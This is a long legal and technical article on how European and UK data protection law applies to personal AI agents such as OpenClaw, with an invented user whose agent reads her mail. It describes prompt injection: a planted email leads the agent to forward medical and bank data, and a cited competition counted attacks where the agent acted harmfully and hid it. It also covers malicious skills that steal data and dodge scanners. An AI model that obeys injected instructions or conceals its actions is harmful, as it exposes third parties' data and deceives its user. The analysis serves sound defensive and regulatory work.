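# How data protection law applies to autonomous personal AI agents

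## What a personal agent is and what data protection law asks

A personal AI agent is software, built on a language model, that reads a person's mail, files and calendar and takes actions in those accounts. It might answer a message, move a meeting or book a train without asking for approval at each step. A company runs a hosted agent as a service on its own systems, while a user installs the controlling software for a self-hosted agent on their own computer or server.

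Data protection law governs how information about people is handled. The main text is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom keeps its own version. The GDPR predates language-model agents, so none of its rules were written with them in mind.

The difficulty is that an agent's user chose to install it, but the friends, clients, doctors and schools who wrote to that user did not. Most of them will never learn that software has read their messages. Who is responsible to them depends heavily on technical detail. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI that an agent's design, including which data and tools it can access, affects how data protection law applies to it.

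### The parts of an agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists what separates an agent from a language model on its own. An agent breaks a goal into steps, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself (for example, by sending an email or writing a file), and adjusts its plan based on the results.

The central part of a personal agent is a controlling program, ordinary software that runs continuously, checks for new messages or scheduled tasks, and connects the other parts. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source program whose developers document how it works in some detail.

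The controlling program cannot interpret a letter from a school, so it sends the text to a language model, usually over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model returns text, which may be an answer or a request for an action, such as a calendar search. If it is a request, the controlling program performs the action and sends the result back to the model for another round. The agent and the model often come from different companies, and Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act treats them as two separate objects with separate obligations. For data protection, the split matters because a second company now receives the mail.

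The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, explains in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that a language model by itself has no memory. Developers therefore add one. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files on the user's machine: one for the user's preferences and relationships, one for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. The user can ask the agent to remember something, but the agent also writes many notes without being asked. Before condensing a long conversation, the program silently prompts the model to save whatever seems important. A background process, on by default, later adds the highest-scoring notes to the long-term file, except those from untrusted sources.

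Skills are add-ons, often written by strangers, that give an agent a new ability. OpenClaw's developers advise users to treat skill folders as trusted code, which means installing only skills they would trust to run on their own computer.

An agent needs passwords or access tokens to get into a mailbox, and it acts there with the user's own rights. OpenClaw can run commands, read and write files, use the network and send messages. According to its documentation in May 2026, commands ran without an approval prompt by default in single-user set-ups, which the developers called intentional. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described more conservative defaults for who may contact the agent, but an agent with the messaging tool could still send messages across conversations and messaging services unless the user restricted it. The developers acknowledge that no setup is "perfectly secure".

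### One email on its way through

Anna, an invented example, runs a self-hosted agent on a laptop at home. It has access to a mailbox and calls an outside model. A friend writes to ask whether they can move Thursday's lunch, because of a hospital scan that morning. With a set-up like OpenClaw's, the message travels roughly like this:

1. The message arrives on the servers of Anna's mail provider, where it would be with or without an agent. The controlling program fetches it. There is now a copy on the laptop.
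2. The program assembles a package of text for the model. In the description given in freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the package includes basic instructions, a short list of skills and a set of files loaded at the start. Those files include the agent's long-term memory, so notes about other people go into the same package as the friend's message.
3. The package goes to the model provider. Personal data leaves the computer, and the friend's hospital scan is now on the machines of a company with which the friend may never have dealt.
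4. The model's output calls for Anna's calendar and perhaps for earlier messages from the same friend. The program fetches them and sends them off in a second call. More data leaves, about more people.
5. If the agent checks a restaurant's free tables, that query leaves too. The AEPD describes such calls as "de facto partial outputs": they are not the result the user asked for, and the user may not notice them.
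6. The agent sends a reply. It leaves through the mail provider, as any reply would, and a copy stays in the sent-mail folder.
7. The program saves a transcript of the session to disk. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, transcripts can contain private messages and the output of tools, and any program or person with access to the disk can read them.
8. The agent may save a note about the scan, which makes one more copy. To let the agent search its notes by meaning, the software turns them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The default service for this in OpenClaw is OpenAI's, so the text of the notes can leave the computer again. A user who picked some other company for the main model may be sending data to two.

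"Self-hosted" describes where the controlling program runs, but data may still leave that machine. The AEPD notes that the parts of an agent could all run locally, all run externally, or be split between the two. If Anna ran both the model and the embeddings on the laptop, the model calls and the note search would stay there, but web queries and replies would still go out. Agent files stored on the laptop can also be copied elsewhere if their folder synchronises with another service, which is one of the things OpenClaw's built-in security check looks for.

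The provider accumulates many people's mail. The AEPD warns that a model which serves several different tasks may log the prompts from all of them, and so collect data about people who have no connection to one another. Such data also accumulates on a smaller scale on Anna's laptop, which is why the ICO counts the concentration of personal information in assistants among the new risks.

Suppose the friend later asks Anna to delete the message. Anna deletes it from the mailbox, but the transcript, the day's notes, the search index and whatever the model provider keeps all remain.

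### Prompt injection

All of this happens when the agent works as intended, but outsiders can also misuse it, mainly through prompt injection. The attacker hides text in something the agent will read, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction and follows it. This works because the user's request and a stranger's email both reach the language model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish a real instruction from text that merely looks like one.

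An attacker therefore needs only an email address, not a password or access to the computer. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that restricting who may give the agent commands does not remove the danger, because emails, attachments and web pages can all carry hostile instructions. The attack can take effect when the agent processes the message, so the user may not have to click on anything.

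The same document cites a public competition from 2026 with 272,000 such attacks across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions was probably higher. Even a 0.5 percent success rate matters because email costs almost nothing to send. If that rate held for real mailboxes, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would succeed with about 50. Published success rates exceed 80 percent when attackers adapt to the defences they face.

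A user who runs the model on a home computer to keep friends' mail away from a provider may end up with an agent that a stranger can hijack more easily. Most models that fit on a home computer are small, and smaller models are markedly easier to steer.

OpenClaw's developers therefore recommend using a strong model only as a first layer of defence, backed by hard limits on what the agent can do. These include giving it fewer tools, running risky tools in a closed-off environment, and requiring approval before certain actions. The developers also suggest having a separate agent without tools read untrusted mail and pass on a summary. They assume that some attacks will get through, and these measures reduce what an attacker gains.

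### The basic ideas of the GDPR

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). The friend's name and email address, the time of the scan, and a note that the friend dislikes Thursdays are all personal data. Processing is any operation on such data, such as collecting, storing, consulting, sending or erasing it. Every numbered step above is processing, including those that run entirely on the laptop.

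Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. Two or more parties who decide this together are joint controllers. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for an employer. To see past what it calls the "technological fog" around agents, the AEPD suggests imagining that a human assistant or an outside travel agency did the same job with the same data, working out who would be responsible, and only then asking what the software changes. A private person's purely personal or household activity falls outside the regulation, so in Anna's case it is an open question whether there is a controller at the laptop.

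Where the GDPR applies, the controller must follow the principles in Article 5. They have very different implications when an agent reads the personal data.

- The controller must act lawfully, fairly and transparently. At a minimum, people should be able to find out what happens to their data, and Anna's friend has no idea that an agent reads the messages.
- The data must serve specified and legitimate purposes, and the controller may not drift into incompatible ones. "Help with whatever comes up" is what makes a personal agent attractive and is hardly a specified purpose. The ICO lists purposes that are too broad among the new risks.
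- The controller may use only the data that the purpose needs, which the regulation calls data minimisation. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about one name.
- Data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An agent that saves a wrong guess to memory may build on it for months.
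- The controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Transcripts and daily notes tend to have no end date unless someone sets one.
- The data must be secure against unlawful access and accidental loss. Prompt injection is mainly a threat to this principle.

Article 5 also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance with all of its principles. Detailed logs help with this when an agent's steps vary from one run to the next, but they also store other people's data, and this conflict can't be fully avoided. The AEPD describes logs as both a protection and a risk, depending on their use.

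The controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life or other vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Getting consent from everyone who has ever emailed the user is impractical, so a controller whose agent works in a mailbox will often have to rely on legitimate interests. The interest must then be clear, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it.

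Some kinds of data get stricter treatment. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals, for example, a person's health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. The list includes explicit consent but not legitimate interests. An ordinary mailbox contains a lot of such data, and an agent that goes through everything will read it whether or not the task requires it.

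Data subjects' rights include accessing, correcting and erasing their data and, in some circumstances, objecting to its processing. The AEPD expects organisations to design an agent's memory and logs to support these rights from the start. Adding that support later would be hard, as the example of the friend's deleted message shows.

### Regulators, fines and the British version

Each EU country has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator that enforces the GDPR, such as Spain's AEPD, the Netherlands' AP and Ireland's DPC. The authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidelines. Article 58 lets them demand information, carry out audits and enter premises. They can also warn or reprimand a controller, order it to change its practice or erase data, and ban processing. Bans may matter more for agents than fines, since a ban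 can take a product off a country's market.

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. For violating duties such as risk assessment, security measures and the reporting of data breaches, the maximum is €10 million or, for a company, 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For violating the Article 5 principles, the rules on legal basis or people's rights, the maximum is €20 million or, for a company, 4 percent of that turnover if higher. Actual fines can be far lower.

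When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR as domestic law. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) is that text with the amendments the UK has made since the end of 2020. The definitions and principles above are largely the same in both versions. The ICO enforces the UK version, which has two tiers of fines, capped at £8.7 million or 2 percent of turnover and at £17.5 million or 4 percent. EU decisions made since the split do not bind UK courts, and the two texts can diverge. The ICO is already revising its guidance on automated decisions because of a recent UK statute, the Data (Use and Access) Act.

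The EU text may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing definitions still apply.

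### Anna's agent

In Anna's case, which is invented, the agent has access to a mailbox of 12,000 private and work messages from 900 correspondents. The mailbox holds information about more than 900 people, because correspondents also write about their children, colleagues and patients. The agent can search the whole mailbox and send mail without approval.

One day a message arrives with a hidden instruction. The agent reads the message, follows the instruction and forwards a friend's medical news and a client's bank details to a stranger's address. Every action used permissions that Anna had granted, and nobody guessed a password or broke into the laptop.

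The attacker is responsible for the leak, but a regulator may never find the attacker, and others contributed to it. Anna chose the agent, its purpose and the accounts it could open. The developers of the controlling program chose the defaults, and the model provider supplied the model that treated a stranger's text as an instruction. If a skill played a part, its author contributed too. The AEPD traces an agent's behaviour to the people who develop it, the people who deploy and configure it, and the user who sets its goals. Anna fills the last two roles because she hosts the agent herself. The law may also treat the two leaked items differently. The friend's news belongs to Anna's private life, so forwarding it may count as a household matter, while the client's details belong to her work, so forwarding them may count as a business's failure.

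It is also unclear who must be told. The friend and the client have the most to lose, and the client could still alert the bank. The disclosure looks like a personal data breach under the GDPR, so a regulator may be entitled to a report. It is harder to say whether the other correspondents must be told, because the agent could access their messages the whole time and Anna can rule out further leaks only if the logs are good enough.

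Anna, the developers and the model provider could each have prevented it, but the friend and the client could not. Anna could have given the agent access to fewer emails or required approval before it sent anything. A written risk assessment beforehand might have prompted her to do so. The developers could have made such approval the default. The model provider could have trained a model that resists more attacks, though no provider has yet trained one that resists them all.

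## OpenClaw and the Dutch regulator's warning

On February 12, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) warned by name against OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent. Many of the details above come from its documentation. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released the software less than three months earlier, in November 2025, as Warelay and later renamed it Clawdbot. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, it became Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project.

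OpenClaw spread unusually fast. Fortune (2026) reported that it had more than 145,000 stars by early February on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and by March 2 it had 247,000. Stars are bookmarks that people can give without installing the software. By April the project claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026), but outsiders can hardly check that number because each copy runs on its user's own machine. Krebs on Security (2026) described agents of this kind as popular with developers and IT workers, but Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* also reported OpenClaw on company machines, where employees had installed it with a one-line command.

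Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists what the agent needs access to in order to work as designed: root files, passwords, keys to online services, browser history, cookies, and all files and folders on the system. Users can grant less, but in Bitdefender's experience they regularly choose convenience and give the agent access to the whole disk. Cookies can open an account that is already logged in, so an agent with access to them may reach a mailbox that its user never meant to connect.

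### How many skills are malicious

The most alarming findings concern skills, which users download from a public registry called ClawHub. In late January 2026, the security company Koi began auditing all 2,857 skills then on offer. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of them, or 12 percent, were malicious. The researcher Oren Yomtov ran the audit with an OpenClaw agent's help and validated every finding.

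Of the 341 skills, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. A skill in this campaign might offer to summarise YouTube videos. Its professional-looking documentation lists a prerequisite, which Mac users install by pasting a command into the terminal. The command downloads Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chat logs, and files from the Desktop and Documents folders. Chat logs and documents contain plenty of data about other people, so the theft exposes those people too. Seventeen of the skills posed as connectors to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar services.

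Some of the other six were harder to spot. Two correctly searched a prediction market, but a line deep in the code gave an attacker remote control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. A fake weather skill read the agent's configuration file, which can hold the keys to its model provider, and sent the contents to an outside address.

Other researchers reached very different totals. Bitdefender's automated checker flagged almost 900 skills, nearly 20 percent of the registry. The AP's statement put the share at about a fifth without naming a source, and Bitdefender's count is the closest match. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills against a standard list of language-model risks, identified 49 as likely malicious, about 2 percent. The share Koi found malicious fell to just under 8 percent by February 16, with 824 among more than 10,700 skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills*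 (2026) cites the security firm Antiy's count of at least 1,184 by February 5, more than Koi had found eleven days later. The teams evidently used different samples or different definitions of malicious.

The share of malicious skills in early February was therefore between 2 and 20 percent, and "a fifth" is the top of that range. Koi and Bitdefender also sell protection against such attacks. None of these counts shows how many people installed a malicious skill, but they all show that a few publishers produced many of them. Antiy traced the 1,184 malicious skills it counted to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

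ClawHub has since grown far beyond what people could review by hand. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured an increase from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days between March and June. In June, 78 percent of the skills had no stars or comments, and 58 percent of the skills whose text could be analysed contained signs that they run commands on the computer.

The registry relies on automated review instead. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), this review had rated 0.3 percent of 67,453 skills malicious and 37.8 percent suspicious as of May 31. The 0.3 percent figure is not comparable with the earlier 20 percent, because a language model issued the verdicts and the registry had already removed or marked many of the early malicious skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, also say they are not estimating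 how common malicious skills are. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, often because it can do more than its description discloses.

To test ClawHub's automated review, Xiong and Zhang had two annotators with security experience label 180 skills without seeing any scanner's output, then settle their disagreements. The registry's three scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that the annotators thought needed a closer look. The annotators would also have flagged 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean scan is weaker evidence of safety than the label implies. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archived copy, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

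### Exposed control panels and leaked keys

An attacker can also skip the registry and look for agents that are reachable from the internet. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* reports that the company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 such OpenClaw instances at 28,663 internet addresses. SecurityScorecard counted systems that an outsider could reach, whether or not anyone had broken into them, although the article's headline refers to hackers getting full control of more than 28,000 systems. Even so, most of the deployments it observed had flaws that could let an outsider run commands on them.

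A separate flaw was in the connection between the agent and the user's browser. Version 2026.1.29, from late January, added a check on which website is trying to open that connection. Without this check, a hostile page in a browser tab may be able to connect to an agent on the same computer. ON2IT (2026) advises anyone who ran an older version to replace every password and key the agent could use.

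The largest leak of keys happened at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that another developer launched in late January. According to TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about*, a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million agent keys, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Moltbook's separation from OpenClaw matters legally as well as for OpenClaw's reputation. It is fairly clear that a regulator would question Moltbook's operator, because the operator kept a central database of people's addresses and messages. OpenClaw's developers keep no such database of their users' mail.

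### What has been fixed

ClawHub responded to the February findings by having VirusTotal, a service that pools dozens of antivirus engines, scan its skills. It also added its own review tool, ClawScan, and, in June, a scanner from NVIDIA. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined how well VirusTotal and ClawScan had worked between February and May and found five malicious skills still available for download. One used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and ClawHub's checks had passed it. Another had 22 megabytes of filler in one file to get past the many scanners that skip files that large. Unit 42 reported all five, and OpenClaw's team deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 may not have found every malicious skill.

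Some design weaknesses have lasted longer. At the time of ClawHavoc, anyone with an account older than a week could publish a skill by uploading a single text file, and nobody verified the publisher's identity. In June, Koc and colleagues still described cryptographic signing of skills as a proposal. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 30, made installation easier, but it does not run untrusted code in isolation by default and stores passwords and keys unencrypted.

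Trend Micro argues that OpenClaw's memory, broad permissions and user-controlled settings amplify risks that all agents share, rather than creating a new category of risk. If that is right, fixing OpenClaw would not make the Dutch warning obsolete.

### What the Dutch authority said

The AP addressed its warning to both private users and organisations. According to Security Management, it was concerned about how quickly OpenClaw had become popular. It extended the warning to similar experimental systems because open-source systems of this kind can easily fall short of basic security requirements. The AP named data breaches and account takeovers as the main dangers.

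The regulator's central advice was to keep such agents off systems that hold privacy-sensitive or confidential data. A user could still try OpenClaw on a spare computer with an empty mailbox, but a personal agent is of little use without personal data. Anna, in the invented example, could not follow the advice without changing or giving up her agent, because the mailbox contains a friend's medical news and a client's bank details.

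The Dutch government adopted the advice. In a written answer to parliament on April 29, Aerdts (2026), the state secretary responsible, urged people to be very cautious with experimental agents for now and repeated the AP's advice about sensitive data. Aerdts also acknowledged that responsibility for an agent's actions can become unclear, and said that developers and users should both take robust measures against the risks. For developers, this includes a way to stop or change the system when an unforeseen risk appears. These expectations create no new duties for either group.

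Members of parliament had asked whether existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, are adequate. Aerdts replied that the Act covers agents in listed high-risk uses, such as assessing pupils, and the powerful models that agents run on. The Act also requires the provider of an agent that emails people to make clear that they are dealing with an AI. Sorting one person's mail is unlikely to count as a high-risk use, so the disclosure rule is the one Anna's friend might notice. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

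### The legal weight of a public warning

The AP's statement fits better under its general tasks of making the public aware of risks and publishing opinions than under its power to issue formal warnings. PPC Land, a trade publication, called the statement a "formal warning", but under Article 58(2)(a) of the GDPR, a supervisory authority issues warnings to a controller or processor whose intended processing is likely to infringe the regulation. The AP named a product, but it did not name a controller or examine anyone's particular plans.

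| Measure | Recipient | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement, Articles 57(1)(b) and 58(3)(b) | Anyone | No direct effect |
| Formal warning, Article 58(2)(a) | A particular controller or processor that plans something risky | No ban, but it can count against a recipient that goes ahead and breaks the law |
| Order or ban, Article 58(2)(d) and (f) | A particular controller or processor | Binding, and ignoring it can lead to a fine in the higher tier |
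| Fine, Articles 58(2)(i) and 83 | A particular controller or processor | The recipient must pay, and can go to court |

The AP's statement is not legally binding, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. OpenClaw's developers also had little to appeal against, because the right to a court remedy in Article 78 applies to legally binding decisions.

The statement may still have an indirect effect. Article 83 requires an authority setting a fine to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. A firm that gave an agent access to its client files in January 2026 could plausibly say it had not understood the danger. After February 12, a Dutch firm would find that harder to argue, particularly since organisations have a separate duty to keep personal data secure.

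Hong Kong's privacy commissioner also issued a statement on OpenClaw in 2026. The city's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance places the main duties on the "data user", roughly the GDPR's controller, so there too the author of free software is not the obvious person to pursue. China's central authorities went further in March, when, on security grounds, they restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Those restrictions applied to organisations under state control or close supervision, whereas the AP was advising the general public. The Spanish and British regulators' papers cited in the previous section cover agents in general, not OpenClaw specifically.

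### Developers and skill authors under the GDPR

To go beyond advice, the AP would need a controller, and the people who wrote OpenClaw are probably not controllers of their users' mail. Steinberger, and later the foundation, published code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. They do not receive Anna's messages and did not decide that an agent should read them. Publishing code does not by itself make them controllers, or processors, since they handle no data on Anna's behalf.

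Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default", but it binds only controllers. Software producers are mentioned only in recital 78, which says they should be encouraged to take data protection into account and to make sure that controllers can meet their obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation's articles but impose no duties themselves. If OpenClaw's default settings protect data poorly, the organisation that installed it is responsible under the GDPR, even if it has never read the code.

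The developers are arguably controllers, because they chose the defaults under which the agent takes notes unasked and sends their text to OpenAI, and these choices shape how the data is processed. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Lithuanian public health body that had commissioned a Covid app could be a controller even if it processed no data itself, provided that it took part in deciding why and how the data was processed (case C-683/21).

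The comparison with OpenClaw is weak, however. The Lithuanian body wanted the app for its own purpose, managing the pandemic. OpenClaw's developers have no comparable use for the contents of Anna's mailbox, and Anna can change the defaults. The argument would be much stronger against a developer that collected users' data through its software for analysis or advertising.

Developers are also responsible for services they run themselves. ClawHub has publisher accounts, and whoever operates the registry decides what happens to the account data. Published skills can contain private information too. Before releasing their dataset, Koc and colleagues removed private identifiers and redacted 387 strings that looked like passwords or keys.

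The same test applies to skill authors. If a skill runs entirely on Anna's laptop and sends nothing to its author, the author is in much the same position as OpenClaw's developers. If the skill sends Anna's messages to the author's server for the author's own purposes, the author becomes a controller and owes duties to everyone in those messages. The people who wrote the ClawHavoc skills would be controllers, since they decided to steal the data and what to do with it. That classification does little to help the victims, because a regulator must identify the attackers before it can enforce the law against them.

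Skills that disclose what they do can still raise a data protection problem. Koc and colleagues describe one that copies meeting notes to the user's computer and another that fetches health data from a fitness tracker. ClawHub's review rated both clean, while NVIDIA's scanner gave both a risk score of 100. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct because the skills handle sensitive data and disclose it. But the disclosure reaches only the person who installs the skill, not the coworkers whose remarks are in the meeting notes, and a security review does not check whether there is a legal basis for copying those remarks.

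### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, fills part of this gap by regulating the product. It covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network, and it places duties on the manufacturer even if the manufacturer never handles personal data. The manufacturer must assess security risks, ship the product with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It must also protect stored data, for example through encryption. The product may process only the data that its intended purpose requires, a rule that closely resembles the GDPR's data minimisation principle.

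A manufacturer selling OpenClaw 2.0 as it was in August would have trouble meeting several of these requirements, for example because of the unencrypted passwords. But most of the Act does not apply yet. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and send a first alert within 24 hours. The rules on secure design and defaults apply from December 11, 2027.

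The Act also excludes open-source software that its makers share openly and do not monetise, because it covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributes code to someone else's project has no duties under the Act. But a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product counts as a manufacturer and has to check the open-source components it uses.

The Act has an intermediate category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations such as the OpenClaw Foundation. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, within limits, report exploited vulnerabilities. It does not have to meet the full product requirements, and the Act exempts it from administrative fines. The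 foundation looks like a steward because companies already build services on OpenClaw, but it could become a manufacturer if it began to charge for the software or otherwise make money from it. The article that sets out stewards' duties applies from December 2027.

Skills fit the Act less well. The Act does not cover an author who gives a skill away as a hobby. An author who sells one may be a manufacturer, but it is debatable whether a skill counts as software. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and a skill is mostly a page of instructions in ordinary language. Only about 10 percent of the skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset came with code files. Yet a page of English that tells an agent to read the user's mail and send it elsewhere can do as much damage as a program.

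## An agent run by a private person at home

Suppose Anna connects the agent only to a private mailbox and never uses it for work. The GDPR may then not apply to her at all, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts what a private individual does with other people's data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". If this household exemption covers Anna, she needs no legal basis for letting an agent read her friends' mail, does not have to tell them about it, and has no duty under the GDPR to report a leak. Otherwise, she is a controller with much the same duties as a company.

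Recital 18 describes a purely personal or household activity as one with no connection to a professional or commercial activity. It could include writing letters, keeping addresses, and using social networks or other online services for private purposes. The recital adds that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. The GDPR can therefore apply to an email on the model provider's servers even if it does not apply to the same email on Anna's laptop. The recital does not change the position of OpenClaw's developers, because it refers only to parties that are already controllers or processors.

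The main guidance on where the exemption ends comes from four judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). All four interpret the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the directive worded the exemption the same way, and lawyers still rely on the judgments. The case note *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*, for example, applies the reasoning to the GDPR. The UK GDPR has an almost identical exemption. UK courts also start from these judgments because they all date from before the end of 2020, although the higher courts may depart from them.

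### Four people who lost the exemption

In late 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a maintenance worker and parish catechist in Sweden, built web pages on her home computer for parishioners preparing for confirmation. The pages described 18 colleagues, often with their family circumstances and phone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Lindqvist had not asked their permission, and she took the pages down when she learned that some objected. A Swedish court fined her SEK 4,000. On appeal she argued that EU law did not apply to private people who make web pages in their free time.

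The CJEU disagreed in *Lindqvist* (2003). It held that the exemption covers only activities in the course of people's private or family life. Publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could access it, was "clearly not" such an activity. The court did not ask how many people had visited the pages.

In October 2007, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic, after unknown people had attacked his family and home for several years. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. It had no monitor, and new images overwrote the old ones. Only Ryneš had access to the recordings, and he published none of them. Within two days someone broke a window with a catapult, and the recording helped to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech regulator whether the camera was lawful, and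 the regulator found that Ryneš had filmed passers-by without informing them or getting their consent.

In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the CJEU gave weight to the word "purely". Data protection is a fundamental right, so exceptions to it may go only as far as strictly necessary. Filming is not purely personal if the camera covers even part of a public space, because the camera is then "directed outwards from the private setting" of its owner. Ryneš was therefore subject to the law, but his camera was not necessarily illegal, because his interest in protecting his family and property could still count in his favour. The part of the judgment that helps Anna most is the statement that correspondence and address books remain exempt even if they "incidentally concern" other people's private lives.

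In the Finnish case, *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), Jehovah's Witnesses who preached from door to door wrote down people's names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances as a memory aid for the next visit, without telling them. Their community described the notes as informal and personal. The CJEU held that the exemption did not apply because preaching is meant to reach people outside the preacher's faith and is therefore directed outwards. The preachers also passed some of the data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who wanted no more visits. Freedom of religion protected the preaching but did not make it a household activity. The court also explained that "personal or household" describes the activity of whoever processes the data, not how private the information is to the person it describes. The friend's hospital scan is therefore not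 automatically inside or outside the exemption.

Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers in a Latvian police station while he was giving a statement, and put the video on YouTube to draw attention to what he considered unlawful conduct. The Latvian regulator asked him to remove the video because he had not told the officers what it was for. The CJEU held in *Buivids* (2019) that a single recording counts as processing, and that the household exemption did not apply because he had published the video "without restricting access". It left the Latvian court to decide whether the upload was journalism, for which the law has separate, partial exemptions.

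### What ends the exemption

The judgments yield two tests, and recital 18 supplies a third, the link to work.

| Case | Disclosure to an indefinite public | Reach beyond the private sphere | Link to paid work or business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist | Yes, through a web page | Not examined separately | None |
| Ryneš | None | Yes, the camera covered a footpath | None |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | Yes, in the court's view, through the congregations' lists | Yes, through preaching to outsiders | None |
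| Buivids | Yes, through YouTube | Not examined separately | None |

Failing any one of the tests is enough to lose the exemption. Ryneš lost it even though he shared his recordings with nobody before giving them to the police. None of the four acted for money, so Anna can't rely on being an amateur or having good motives. A link to work can also take an agent out of the exemption, even if the agent never discloses anything to the public.

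### Sorting mail, with and without an outside model

An agent that only sorts Anna's private mail, using a model on the laptop, is very probably exempt. She is handling her own correspondence, which legislators gave as an example of exempt activity in both 1995 and 2016. Having software read the mail makes little difference, because the exemption depends on the activity and has always covered the use of computers. Article 2 also sets no limit on the number of messages or correspondents.

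The argument against applying the household exemption is stronger when an agent sends the messages to a model provider, as most do. The CJEU reads the exemption narrowly, and Ryneš lost it without publishing anything, because his camera also covered an area outside his home. Anna's agent is arguably directed outwards too, because it sends a friend's medical news to a company that the friend did not choose and may not know about.

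The better view is that Anna is still exempt. Sharing data with one company does not make it available to an indefinite number of people, and a connection to the company's servers is not a public space. Ryneš's camera collected data about strangers on a street, whereas Anna's friend wrote to her. Private webmail also depends on an outside company, and few would say that using it makes a person a controller. If using a company's service ended the exemption, recital 18 would have little reason to mention companies that provide the means for household processing. The company's duties to Anna's friends are separate and depend on its own role.

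This conclusion is less certain if Anna allows the provider to train models on her mail. She would then be supplying her friends' messages for the provider's commercial use, which is hard to describe as part of her correspondence. The CJEU has not decided such a case.

### A public post by mistake

Now suppose the agent posts the friend's medical news on a public website. Anna did not want this and learns of it a day later. Whether the exemption still covers her is unsettled, because the CJEU has used two different formulas.

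In Lindqvist's case the CJEU looked at the effect of publication, which had made the data accessible to an indefinite number of people. It took the same approach to Buivids, who had not restricted access to his video. On this reading, it does not matter that Anna neither intended nor expected the post. An accidental post harms the friend as much as a deliberate one, and a narrow exemption should not protect the person whose software caused that harm.

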